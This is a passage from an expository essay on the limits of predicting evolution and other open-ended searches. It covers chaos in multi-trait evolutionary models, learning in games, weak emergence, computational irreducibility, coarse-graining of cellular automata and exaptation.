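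More generally, an initial error δ₀ in a chaotic system grows to about δ₀e^(λt) after time t, while the error is still small. Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. For the doubling rule it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Chaos requires a positive λ, but the system must also stay within a bounded region. Two savings accounts that start one euro apart and earn the same interest drift apart exponentially, yet both balances can be predicted to within a small percentage because they grow along with the error. In a bounded region, the error eventually becomes as large as the region itself, and the forecast is then no better than a guess.

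Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast is useful until δ₀e^(λT) = Δ, which gives a horizon of

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the horizon for the doubling rule is ln(100)/0.69, or about 6.6 steps. This fits the table, where the gap is 0.064 at step 6 and 0.128 at step 7.

Better measurement extends the prediction horizon only a little. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. For the doubling rule, each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten steps.

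### Chaos and chance

Two copies of a chaotic system that start in exactly the same state stay identical for ever, whereas two copies of a random process soon differ. Evolution can involve both chaos and randomness. Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, point out that chance determines whether a particular mutation occurs at a particular moment. If evolution is chaotic, that slight difference may grow until the population has completely different traits. Even a perfect measurement of the starting population would therefore not allow prediction indefinitely far ahead.

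When chance is the only source of unpredictability, quite a lot can still be predicted. Chevin, Gompert and Nosil (2021), in *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment*, studied a gene with two variants, each of which does better when it is rare. The model's behaviour depends mainly on D, the slope, near the equilibrium, of a graph of the change in a variant's frequency per generation against its current frequency. Each generation multiplies any small deviation from the equilibrium by 1 + D. If D is −0.5, half the deviation remains. If D is −1.5, the frequency overshoots and ends up half as far away on the other side. If D is below −2, the overshoots grow at first, and then the frequency settles into a regular cycle. Chaos begins when D is somewhere between −3 and −3.5.

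Chevin and colleagues first added random changes in the environment. With D between −2 and 0, these changes kept the frequency fluctuating, but a fall tended to follow each rise. The last change then predicts D²/4 of the variance in the next one. They also tried an environment that cycled regularly every 20 generations. Populations that started with almost the same frequencies followed the same path until D fell below about −3.5. Their paths then had almost nothing in common, although nothing in the model was random after the start.

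Measured values of D are well short of the values that would produce chaos. Chevin and colleagues took or calculated them from earlier studies of four species: −0.23 for a flowering plant, −0.27 for laboratory fruit flies, −0.95 for a damselfly and −1.06 for a stick insect. For the stick insect, each change would predict about 28% of the variance in the next. But four species are a small sample, and all the studies concerned simple differences, such as colour, between a few distinct types.

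### Many traits evolving together

Ispolatov and Doebeli expected chaos to be much more common when many traits evolve together. They modelled a population in which all individuals are practically the same, described by d numbers x₁ to x_d, one for each trait. The environment can support K(x) individuals of type x. K is largest when every trait is zero and falls as traits become more extreme. A rare mutant of type y also suffers from competition with the residents, whose strength is α(y, x). Its growth rate is

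1 − α(y, x)K(x)/K(y).

The population evolves in the direction in which this growth rate rises most steeply. As the residents evolve, the competition that the next mutant faces also changes. For example, a preference for a certain food gives less of an advantage once everyone else has it. Selection therefore depends on the population's current state, as it did in rock-paper-scissors, except that the traits themselves now change.

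Ispolatov and Doebeli did not choose a particular form of competition. They approximated its effect on selection by terms that contain one trait or a product of two, which gives

dx_i/dt = Σ_j b_ij x_j + Σ_jk a_ijk x_j x_k − x_i³.

The coefficient b_ij measures how trait j affects selection on trait i, and a_ijk measures the joint effect of traits j and k. The last term comes from K and pulls extreme trait values back, so the population stays within a bounded region. If each trait affected only selection on itself, every trait would settle at a resting value, so any chaos must come from interactions between traits.

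Since nobody knows the real coefficients, Ispolatov and Doebeli drew them at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each number of traits, they generated 50 random systems and ran each from four random starting points (only one for the largest systems, with 200 traits). To estimate λ, they repeatedly nudged the population slightly and measured how fast the nudged and original versions separated over a short time. They classed a trajectory as chaotic if λ was above 0.1, as settling to rest if below −0.1, and as a cycle or near-cycle if in between.

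Chaos became appreciable at about 15 traits and dominant at about 35. With 75 or more traits, practically every trajectory was chaotic. (Even if all 50 randomly sampled systems were chaotic, as many as 6% of all such systems might not be.) *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems* (Ispolatov, Doebeli and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in this equation and two variants with more complicated interactions. With three traits, only about one trajectory in 10,000 to 100,000 was chaotic, while with about 50 nearly all were.

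The 2013 paper also gives a rough explanation. A population can come to rest only at a point that is stable in every direction, because otherwise a small disturbance pushes it away. Ispolatov and Doebeli estimated that each direction is stable with a probability of about 0.85. If the directions are independent, the probability that all d are stable is 0.85^d, which is about 9% for 15 traits and about five in a million for 75. The chance of chaos also depends on the number of resting points, and their formula fits the simulations only if that number is 3d. This looks too low, because without interactions each trait can have three resting values, which gives up to 3^d combinations. With that many points, the formula would predict almost no chaos. The argument makes it plausible that any one resting point is unstable, but the simulations are much better evidence that chaos is common.

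### How long is the horizon?

In the model, λ and the speed at which the traits change both grow roughly as d². If time is measured in units of 1/d², λ is about 0.2 per unit for large systems, and a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by about 35 units.

Ispolatov and Doebeli illustrate the divergence with two populations that have 150 traits and start 0.001 apart. By the horizon formula, the distance between them should reach 100 after about 58 time units. That is still less than a tenth of the typical distance between unrelated populations. In their run of 100 time units, the two populations stayed close for a long time and then moved to completely different regions. Some traits may remain predictable longer than others, because nearby trajectories usually separate in only a small fraction of the possible directions.

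The number of generations in one unit of the model's time depends on how often mutations occur and how large they are. Ispolatov and Doebeli set the resulting rate to 1 for every trait, which leaves the number of generations unspecified. Their conclusion that evolution is "generally unpredictable in the long term" is therefore compatible with good forecasts over any period that matters to a breeder or a doctor.

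### What the result rests on

The result assumes random coefficients, interactions between many traits, a population of a single type and a constant environment. Ispolatov and Doebeli defend the random coefficients by arguing that any model of this kind has the same general form, at least approximately. If almost all equations of that form are chaotic, a realistic one probably is too. This is reasonable if real organisms resemble random draws, but they may not. In a random system with 75 traits, 5,625 joint terms affect selection on each trait. Real traits might interact mostly in small groups, which would make the effective number of dimensions much smaller. Chaos still appeared when Ispolatov and Doebeli scaled down the coefficients so that the total strength of the interactions did not increase with the number of traits, so sheer strength is not what causes it.

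It is also unclear how many traits matter for competition in a real species. Ispolatov and Doebeli cite the complexity of bacterial metabolism and the many genetic differences between recently separated fish species, but they concede that direct data are scarce. Many genes may also correspond to only a few traits that evolve independently.

Observations of wild populations can't easily show whether evolution generates chaos of its own. Dercole and Rinaldi (2011), in *Evolutionary dynamics can be chaotic*, explain that records of evolving traits are typically too short for statistical tests of chaos. Fossil records can be longer, but they often come from species that lived through highly chaotic changes in climate, so a chaotic record might show only that the species responded to the climate.

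### A changing environment

Rego-Costa, Débarre and Chevin (2018), in *Chaos and the (un)predictability of evolution in a changing environment*, dropped the assumption of a constant environment by making the optimal trait values oscillate in a system that would be chaotic by itself. Strong oscillations made chaos less likely and damped the chaotic fluctuations that remained. Weak oscillations could make chaos more likely, but even then the population followed the environment more closely than before.

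A population can be chaotic and still fairly predictable. Suppose the optimal body length of a fish swings between 20 and 40 centimetres, while chaos moves the population's average by at most 2 centimetres around the optimum. A forecaster who knows the optimum can predict the average to within 2 centimetres indefinitely. Chevin and colleagues note that this works only if the environmental swings are larger than the chaotic ones. The forecaster must also predict the environment, which may be just as hard.

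A changing environment can sometimes cause chaos rather than suppress it. Occhipinti (2025) studied plankton abundance rather than the evolution of traits, and found that regular forcing could induce chaos if biological interactions already produced oscillations. Random temperature changes could induce it even without those oscillations.

### More species

The 2013 model also leaves out diversification. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (Doebeli and Ispolatov, 2017) lets a population split into several species, with the strongest competition between species with similar traits. The simulations set a maximum number of species and regularly split one species into two slightly different ones until they reached that maximum. If the two did not grow apart, the program merged them again. Doebeli and Ispolatov ran 100 random systems for each maximum and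 measured how fast the traits were still changing at the end.

A single species usually stopped evolving, in about 85% of systems with two traits and 74% of those with four. Adding a few more species made continuing change more likely, because similar species kept driving each other's traits apart. But when the community approached the largest number of species that could coexist, change slowed or stopped in nearly all systems, apparently because no species had unoccupied trait combinations left to evolve toward. In one system with three traits, the traits of 12 species kept changing irregularly. When Doebeli and Ispolatov let the number of species in the same system grow to its limit, about 30, the traits changed about 60 times more slowly.

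This qualifies the earlier result, but it may not apply where chaos is most common. Doebeli and Ispolatov simulated at most four traits, because the number of species needed to fill a community grows exponentially with the number of traits. They expect the same slowdown in any number of dimensions, but a community with 75 traits might need more species to fill it than could ever arise. Doebeli and Ispolatov also measured the speed of evolution rather than λ, so some of the communities that kept evolving may not have been strictly chaotic.

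The calm may also be temporary. Doebeli and Ispolatov suggest that evolution occasionally adds a new dimension, such as the ability to fly, which makes room for more species and starts another burst of rapid change. An open-ended search would presumably keep adding dimensions. The fossil and family-tree evidence for such bursts is mixed. One large analysis in 2010 found little sign that traits evolve fastest early in a group's history, but later studies found this pattern in seabirds, cichlid fish and dinosaurs.

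### Two players learning a game

Learning can produce the same kind of feedback, because each player's best move depends on what the other is learning to do. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each and randomly generated payoffs. Each player keeps a score Q_i for every move i and updates it after each round:

Q_i(t + 1) = (1 − α)Q_i(t) + Σ_j Π_ij y_j(t).

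Here y_j is the probability that the opponent plays move j, and Π_ij is the payoff for playing move i against move j. The player then chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQ_i). α measures how quickly players forget, and β measures how strongly they favour moves with high scores. If α is zero, players never forget, and the model corresponds to the replicator equation. The parameter Γ measures how the two players' payoffs are related. The game is zero-sum when Γ is −1, and the payoffs are unrelated when Γ is 0.

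With short memories and nearly zero-sum games, the players tended to settle on fixed strategies. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, they typically kept changing their strategies, either in a regular cycle or chaotically. The chaos had the most dimensions when players forgot almost nothing and Γ, the correlation between their payoffs, was about −0.6. Galla and Farmer did not understand why. In their most complex example, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the player chose it often. Some games looked irregular for a long time and then suddenly settled.

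A forecaster who has only a record of past play can search it for a similar situation and see what happened next, but this works only if the chaos has few dimensions. Finding a match to within a tenth of the range in each of D dimensions takes very roughly 10^D observations, which is feasible when D is 2 but not when it is 20. Galla and Farmer conjecture that there are games with high-dimensional chaos that no learning method could master.

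They are more optimistic about predicting the type of behaviour. Anyone who knows α, β and Γ can estimate well whether the players will settle, without simulating the game. For large games and slow learning, only Γ and the ratio α/β matter. The estimate assumes that the game resembles a random one, which a game with special structure, such as chess, may not. Values of α and β fitted to human players suggest that people may learn near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with few moves.

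Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, looked for the cause in the smallest case, two players with two moves each. If the players respond quickly to payoffs, the outcome depends on whether their best replies form a cycle. In matching pennies, for example, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so someone always has a reason to switch. Such games commonly produce regular cycles or low-dimensional chaos, while games without such a cycle settle. If the players forget quickly or barely respond to payoffs, they settle on a nearly random mixture of moves, even in the cyclic games.

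In this classification of very small games, Pangallo and colleagues list 16 possible orderings of the payoffs, two of which give a cycle. If all payoffs are independent, each ordering is equally likely, so one random game in eight has a cycle. The share rises to one in three if the game is zero-sum. We can infer little from these figures about games with 50 moves, where a cycle can form in many more ways. A cycle in a small game also might not last, since a player who noticed the pattern could exploit it. Pangallo and colleagues reply that working out the pattern takes effort, and that several players trying to outguess each other can easily create new complexity.

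### The regularity inside the chaos

Ispolatov and Doebeli's model also has a regularity. With more than about 15 traits, most chaotic trajectories eventually cover nearly the whole range available to them. They recorded how much time a trait spent at each value and divided the values by d, the number of traits. In high dimensions, the resulting distribution was the same regardless of the trait, the number of traits or the random coefficients.

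The distribution has three peaks. One is at zero, where the environment supports the largest population, and the other two lie at equal distances on either side. The typical distance of a trait from zero is about 0.48d, where d is the number of traits, so it is about 48 in a system with 100 traits. A forecaster can know this before the run starts, without knowing any of the coefficients or anything about the starting population.

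Ispolatov and colleagues attribute the regularity to the large number of interactions. Thousands of terms affect each trait, and most of them do not contain the trait itself, so their sum behaves much like a random force with a normal distribution, whatever the individual coefficients are. When they replaced the sum with such a force and adjusted how quickly it changed, they reproduced the distribution of trait values fairly well. The shape of that distribution depends on the general form of the equation, including the term that pulls extreme traits back, so a forecaster would have to know what limits the traits.

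This shared distribution is the kind of regularity that Ecoffet and colleagues hoped for, in a system whose individual trajectories nobody can predict far ahead, but it is quite limited. The traits share one distribution partly because the random coefficients have the same statistics for every trait, and there is no reason to expect this in real organisms. The distribution also describes only one trait at a time. It gives the share of time that a trait will spend at extreme values, but not when this will happen or which other traits will be extreme at the same moment.

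## Emergence and the limits of shortcuts to an outcome

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure a starting state perfectly. A programmer can know a computer simulation's exact starting state and every rule, but there may still be no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run the program.

### Weak emergence

Bedau (1997) turned this idea into a definition in *Weak Emergence*. A large-scale fact about a system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. For a closed, deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state. Such a fact is not mysterious, because the parts fully determine it. Bedau treats the need for simulation as a property of the system rather than a limit of human ability, so even an unlimited intelligence would have to simulate it.

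His simplest example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once according to the states of nearby cells. In Life, each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

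Some patterns are easy to forecast. A five-cell pattern called a glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after a million steps on an empty grid it will have moved 250,000 cells. The R-pentomino also has five cells, but it grows irregularly and throws off gliders and other debris. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

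A shortcut may exist even if nobody has found one, and now that somebody has run the R-pentomino, anyone can look up the result. The definition therefore works better for general questions, such as whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle, than for questions about a single pattern. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the definition should also require the large-scale state to have a much shorter description than a full list of its details.

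Weakly emergent facts can still be statistically predictable. It is usually impossible to tell by inspection whether a random Life pattern will soon produce a glider, but anyone can run many random patterns and measure how often it happens.

Bedau also gives an evolutionary example. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated agents search a grid for food, and their genes determine how they respond to what they sense. Bedau and a colleague added a gene that set each agent's own mutation rate. The rates typically fell until they clustered between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In one run, the researchers scrambled every agent's behavioural genes. The average mutation rate rose while the population relearned how to find food, then fell back. The researchers could not derive the range where mutation rates settled from the model's rules, but earlier experiments with fixed rates had led them to expect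 that evolution would favour rates near it.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram applied a similar idea to whole systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that a system is computationally irreducible if no algorithm can find its state after a million steps faster than by working through every step. Wolfram suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

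A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. The doubling rule in the previous section is chaotic, but anyone who knows the starting number exactly can calculate the state after t steps directly, as the fractional part of 2^t times that number. From a start of exactly 0.3, the values from step 1 onwards repeat in the cycle 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, so the value at step 1,000,000 is 0.8. Chaotic systems are hard to predict because errors in the measured starting state grow. The essential long-term behaviour of an undecidable system is unpredictable "even from total knowledge of the initial condition", according to a passage quoted in *Biological arrow of time* (2024).

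Wolfram's evidence came mainly from experiments with the elementary cellular automata. Each is a single row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes: those that settle to a steady state, those that produce periodic or nested patterns, those that look random, and those in which localised structures move and interact. He hypothesised that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible.

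Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation if the starting row encodes it suitably. Even rule 110 has easy cases, such as a row of zeros, which never changes.

A faster computer can also reach the outcome of an irreducible process before the process itself does. This helps a researcher who studies a small digital ecosystem, but not someone who wants to predict a search that already runs on the fastest machines available. Nobody can simulate every detail of a flask of living bacteria, even slowly.

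### Learning that can run any program

A stronger result concerns the replicator equation, which describes how the shares of competing types change. The result relies on the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of symbols. At each step, it reads one symbol, and a fixed table determines from that symbol and the current state which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether it moves one place along the tape. It stops if it enters a halting state. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

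A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a program will ever halt, which is Turing's halting problem from the first section. If an algorithm could always tell, a programmer could write a program that runs this algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping for ever if the forecast is "halts" and halting if it is "runs for ever". Either forecast would be wrong, so no such algorithm can exist.

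Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, prove that the replicator equation can simulate a universal Turing machine for some payoff matrix. They combine two results from 2021. Robert Cardona and colleagues constructed a smooth flow on a 17-dimensional sphere in which a moving point carries out the machine's computation. Andrade and colleagues showed that the replicator equation can exactly reproduce a broad class of other equations if the game has enough types. To connect these results, they extended the flow into the space around the sphere so that points off the sphere move towards it, shifted the coordinates to make them all positive, and translated the flow into the shares of types in a population.

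In the resulting game, a starting mixture of types encodes a program and its input, and a region of mixtures encodes a halted machine with a given output. The population enters that region if and only if the program halts with that output. An algorithm that could always tell whether a population will ever reach a given region would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

It is unclear how much this matters for real learning. The proof guarantees only that such a game exists with at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ types, although Andrade and colleagues think this bound is far too high. They also note that specific games may avoid the problem, as rock-paper-scissors does. In a common version of the learning process that moves in separate steps, errors accumulate, so they could imitate only machines for which running a fixed number of steps shows whether they ever halt.

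Andrade and colleagues also conclude that whether learning converges to an equilibrium is undecidable in general, because it is a special case of whether learning reaches a given region. That doesn't follow, since a special case of an undecidable problem may be decidable. The regions in the proof represent halted machines, and the paper does not show that these regions contain equilibria.

### Undecidable evolution

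*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) applies computability theory to open-ended evolution. The system it studies is deterministic and has infinitely many possible states, and the forecaster knows its starting state and rule completely. The system counts as adapted at a given time if a program of at most ε bits can compute the environment from the system's state. Because the environment may change, the system may have to adapt repeatedly. Its evolution is strongly open-ended if the complexity of the adapted states keeps growing without large drops. The complexity measures count only structure, so a random string scores as low as a repetitive one.

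They prove that no algorithm can compute all the times at which such a system is adapted. Suppose an algorithm could compute the time of the i-th adaptation for every i. Then the algorithm, the system's rule and the number i would be enough to describe the state at that time. The algorithm and the rule have fixed length, and most large values of i are effectively random, so these values add almost no structure. The complexity of the adapted states therefore could not keep growing as the definition requires. A corollary also rules out any algorithm that lists just an infinite subset of these times.

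But a computer that can run both the system and its environment can produce such a list by brute force. For each time, it tries every program of up to ε bits on the system's state, returning to unfinished programs to run them for longer. Whenever a program outputs the environment, the computer adds that time to the list, so it eventually finds every adapted time, though not in order. The corollary rules out such a list, so no system can meet all the definitions if a computer can run both it and its environment. The paper's one example of strong open-endedness fits this, because no computer can carry out the example's rule of evolution. For an ordinary digital ecosystem, the theorem therefore limits how steadily this kind of complexity can grow, rather than how well anyone can predict it.

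### Deadlines and approximate answers

Undecidability rules out a method that correctly answers every case of a question with no time limit. Conway proved that the Game of Life can imitate a universal Turing machine, so no algorithm can determine, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle. Individual cases can still be answered, as when simulating the R-pentomino for 1,103 steps showed that it settles. A question with a time limit, such as whether a pattern will settle within 10,000 steps, is always decidable, because someone can run the pattern for that long.

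Most practical forecasts of a search have a deadline, so they can in principle be made by simulating the search up to that point, although the simulation may take too much computation to be useful. An undecidable problem may have an algorithm that answers 99% of the cases people care about and returns no answer for the rest. Undecidability alone doesn't show whether such an algorithm exists.

Some broad questions about long-run learning in games are fairly easy. Game theorists have traditionally expected players to end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) notes that no known learning process with easily computed steps is guaranteed to reach one in every game. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts a different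 kind of end point.

Suppose two drivers each choose the left or right side of the road, and both prefer to match. An arrow leads from one combination of choices to another whenever one driver can make that switch without ending up worse off. If the first driver is on the left and the second on the right, either can switch to match the other. No arrow leads away from "both left" or "both right", so each is a sink equilibrium. In larger games, a sink equilibrium may be a group of combinations that the players keep moving between but never leave.

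In the model, the probability of a switch is proportional to the gain from it. If the first driver would gain three times as much from switching as the second, the pair has a 75% chance of ending up on the right. Hakim and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that computes these probabilities for games of any size if the players start from definite choices. For other starting points, they estimated the probabilities quite accurately by repeated simulation.

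These forecasts apply to the replicator equation with a little random noise, in the limit as the noise disappears. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that some of the end points, the sink equilibria that form a cycle, are also attractors of the equation without noise. The algorithm's efficiency is limited because it needs the full table of payoffs, which grows exponentially with the number of players. For some games with a compact description, even finding the sink equilibria is intractable.

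### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether a system whose detailed behavior seems to have no shortcut can have one at a larger scale. They divided the row of an elementary automaton into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule for the coarse cells. Converting the blocks and running this rule for one step always had to produce the same row as running the original automaton for N steps and then converting the blocks.

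Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. Take blocks of three cells, and let a coarse cell be 1 only if its block is 111. Here are 15 cells, with zeros beyond both ends at the start:

| Step | Cells under rule 146 | Coarse cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
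| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The coarse cells follow rule 128, a much simpler rule under which a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1. We can check this by working backwards. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start.

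This gives a shortcut, because a solid stretch of coarse 1s loses one cell at each end per coarse step. A stretch of 100 therefore disappears after exactly 50 coarse steps, or 150 original ones. The coarse row omits the finer detail, such as the lone 1 in the fourth block at step 3. Israeli and Goldenfeld also changed a small part of the starting row without changing the coarse cells. The change spread without limit through the detailed pattern, but the coarse forecast stayed exactly right.

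Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under mirroring, swapping 0 and 1, or both. They did not know whether these failures had a deeper cause or whether searching larger blocks, with more computing power, would find coarse versions of these rules too.

The figure of 240 makes prediction look easier than it is, because a coarse version need not be simple. One coarse version of rule 110 only reduces the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 63 symbols. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the one proven case, and its predictable coarse version gives a forecaster almost no information. In that version, a coarse cell is 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for every other block. Because 01010 can appear only in the starting row, every coarse cell is 0 after the start, and a forecaster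 learns only that this block will not reappear.

A longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, includes a somewhat better case, an automaton with 14 possible values per cell that can simulate every other cellular automaton. Its designers had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells keep their values in those cases. They then found a coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly represents three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the more complicated activity around them.

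Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. The rule for a large block needs an enormous table, but a short program can generate that table from the original rule. In their experiments, random rules with shorter descriptions were more likely to have coarse versions, even after they excluded trivial coarse versions such as rule 110's. They could not prove the conjecture, and even if a coarse version exists, it may omit what a forecaster wants to know.

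### When a higher level predicts itself

The method above requires exact agreement, which suits deterministic automata but few real systems. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, developed a theory that also covers random processes. Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarse description of it. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

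where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, someone who knows the history of Z cannot predict its future any better by also learning all the details of X.

Their example is a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, picked at random, may move to the other chamber. Suppose it always moves, and 30 of 40 molecules are on the left. The number on the left then falls by one with a probability of 30/40, or 75%, and rises by one with a probability of 25%. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the count is closed. It tends towards 20. If some molecules moved less readily than others, the count would no longer be closed, because the probabilities would depend on which molecules were on the left.

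This suggests a practical test for systems whose next step depends only on their present state. A forecaster can group the detailed states into classes and check whether all the states in a class have the same probability of moving to each of the other classes. If they do, future classes can be predicted as well from the current class as from the detailed state. This can greatly reduce the computation needed. In some models of refugee movements, for example, a forecaster can simulate only the number of people at each location, rather than every person, and still get exact probabilities for those numbers.

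Rosas and colleagues also prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, provided that X includes everything relevant. Under causal closure, setting Z gives as much control over Z's future as setting every detail of X. This bears on whether attractors might be "exploitable" as well as predictable, because a description sufficient for the best possible forecast is also sufficient for the best possible control.

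A closed description may still give poor forecasts. Pure noise is closed because no further detail helps to predict it, but its next value is still a guess. Rosas and colleagues therefore add computational closure, which compares the simplest predictive models at the two levels. In a computationally closed system, merging states in the detailed model gives the coarse model. Informational closure implies computational closure if Z is a function of the current state of X, but the reverse does not hold. Comparing the models also shows when a closed description, such as that of pure noise, has no useful structure.

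The paper's case studies are fixed models of gases, magnets, networks and memory, not evolving populations. A review, *Emergence* (2025), finds it unclear how the closures relate to emergence as novelty, the sense that matters most for open-ended search. Evolution might often fail the test even without new classes. Suppose two strains of bacteria both survive an antibiotic by pumping it out, but one is a single mutation away from breaking the drug down and the other needs three. The strains belong to the same class but have different chances of moving to the class that breaks the drug down, so a forecaster would need to know their genotypes.

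## Exaptation and the difficulty of foreseeing new uses

A forecaster who sorts bacteria by how they survive an antibiotic has already decided which of their abilities matter, but a different ability can become important later as they evolve. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. Someone who had studied feathers only as insulation would have had no reason to consider flight a possible outcome.

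### Traits with an earlier function, and traits with none

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, called such cases exaptations. An exaptation is a useful trait that arose for some other reason and took on its current role later, whereas an adaptation was built by natural selection for its current role.

Some exaptations, such as feathers, had an earlier function, but others had none. A newborn mammal's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps the head pass through the birth canal. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles also have unfused skull bones, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. He inferred that the gaps between the bones result from how skulls grow and that mammals happened to benefit from them.

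A trait can change its use several times. Gould and Vrba describe a scenario, without vouching for it, in which feathers first gave warmth, larger feathers on the arms then helped to catch insects, and these later served for flight. The black heron now also spreads its wings to shade shallow water while fishing. After a change of use, selection usually refines the trait for its new role, so a modern flight feather is a mixture of exaptation and adaptation.

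Gould and Vrba write that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects". Selection for warmth did not depend on whether feathers would later be useful for flying. A forecast based only on selection pressures will therefore miss the later use. A forecast based on the trait itself might do better, since an engineer who saw a light, broad surface on a dinosaur's arm could have thought of flight.

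### From jaw to ear

Mammals have three small bones in the middle ear that carry sound from the eardrum to the inner ear. Two of them, the hammer and the anvil, come from an old jaw joint. In reptiles, the articular bone of the lower jaw hinges on the quadrate bone of the skull. The articular became the hammer and the quadrate became the anvil. Meng and Mao (2024), in *On the earliest evolution of the mammaliaform teeth, jaw joint*, trace the change through five fossil animals:

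1. *Morganucodon*, about 200 million years ago, had two jaw joints side by side. A new joint between the main bone of the lower jaw and the skull carried most of the load. The bones of the old joint had shrunk and were taking on a role in hearing.
2. In *Dianoconodon*, the old joint was smaller still and could not bear much stress.
3. In *Feredocodon*, the old joint served only for hearing, but its bones still sat in a groove in the jaw, so chewing interfered with hearing.
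4. In *Liaoconodon*, the bones had come away from the jaw, and only a rod of hardened cartilage still connected them to it.
5. In *Origolestes*, the ear bones had separated from the rod too, so the animal could chew and hear independently.

These animals show successive stages but are not a line of ancestors and descendants. *Feredocodon*, for instance, belongs to a side branch.

The new joint had little to do with hearing at first. *Q&A: Morphological insights into evolution* attributes it to changes in the jaw muscles and teeth, and explains that the new joint allowed the old one to shrink. Someone who knew everything about how an early reptile ate would have had little reason to predict a better ear.

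The last steps in the evolution of the mammalian middle ear look much easier to foresee once the earlier ones have happened. In *Monotreme development reveals ancestral mechanisms of mammalian middle ear and jaw evolution*, Rawson, Anthwal and colleagues (2026) note that, on some proposed family trees, the ear separated from the jaw up to eight times independently. They found that young echidnas break down the connecting cartilage with the same type of cell as mice and opossums. If researchers suppress these cells in mice, the cartilage persists and turns to bone, much as in the fossils. A fairly simple change in the timing of development could therefore have separated the ear each time.

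Even the new jaw joint may have been less of a fluke than it seems. *Brazilian fossils reveal homoplasy in the oldest mammalian jaw joint* describes a relative of the mammals' ancestors in which contact between the same two bones evolved separately, about 17 million years earlier.

### Abilities that come free

Famous examples can't show how common potential exaptations are, because biologists notice the ones that turned out to be useful. *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems* (Barve and Wagner, 2013) reports a systematic search for them in metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the materials of a cell.

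Barve and Wagner used a catalogue of more than 5,000 known reactions and described an organism's metabolism as a subset of them. A program started with the network of the bacterium *E. coli* and made long series of random changes to its reactions. It accepted a change only if the network could still make all 63 essential building blocks of the cell from one chosen carbon source, such as glucose, plus oxygen and simple minerals. The researchers collected 500 random networks for each of 50 carbon sources and then tested every network on the other 49.

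Of the networks required to live on glucose, 96% could also live on at least one other carbon source. They could live on an average of 4.86 additional sources, and 37% could live on six or more. Glucose was not unusual, since the average was higher for 18 of the 50 sources. It was highest for acetate, at 9.75, and only 0.1 for deoxyadenosine.

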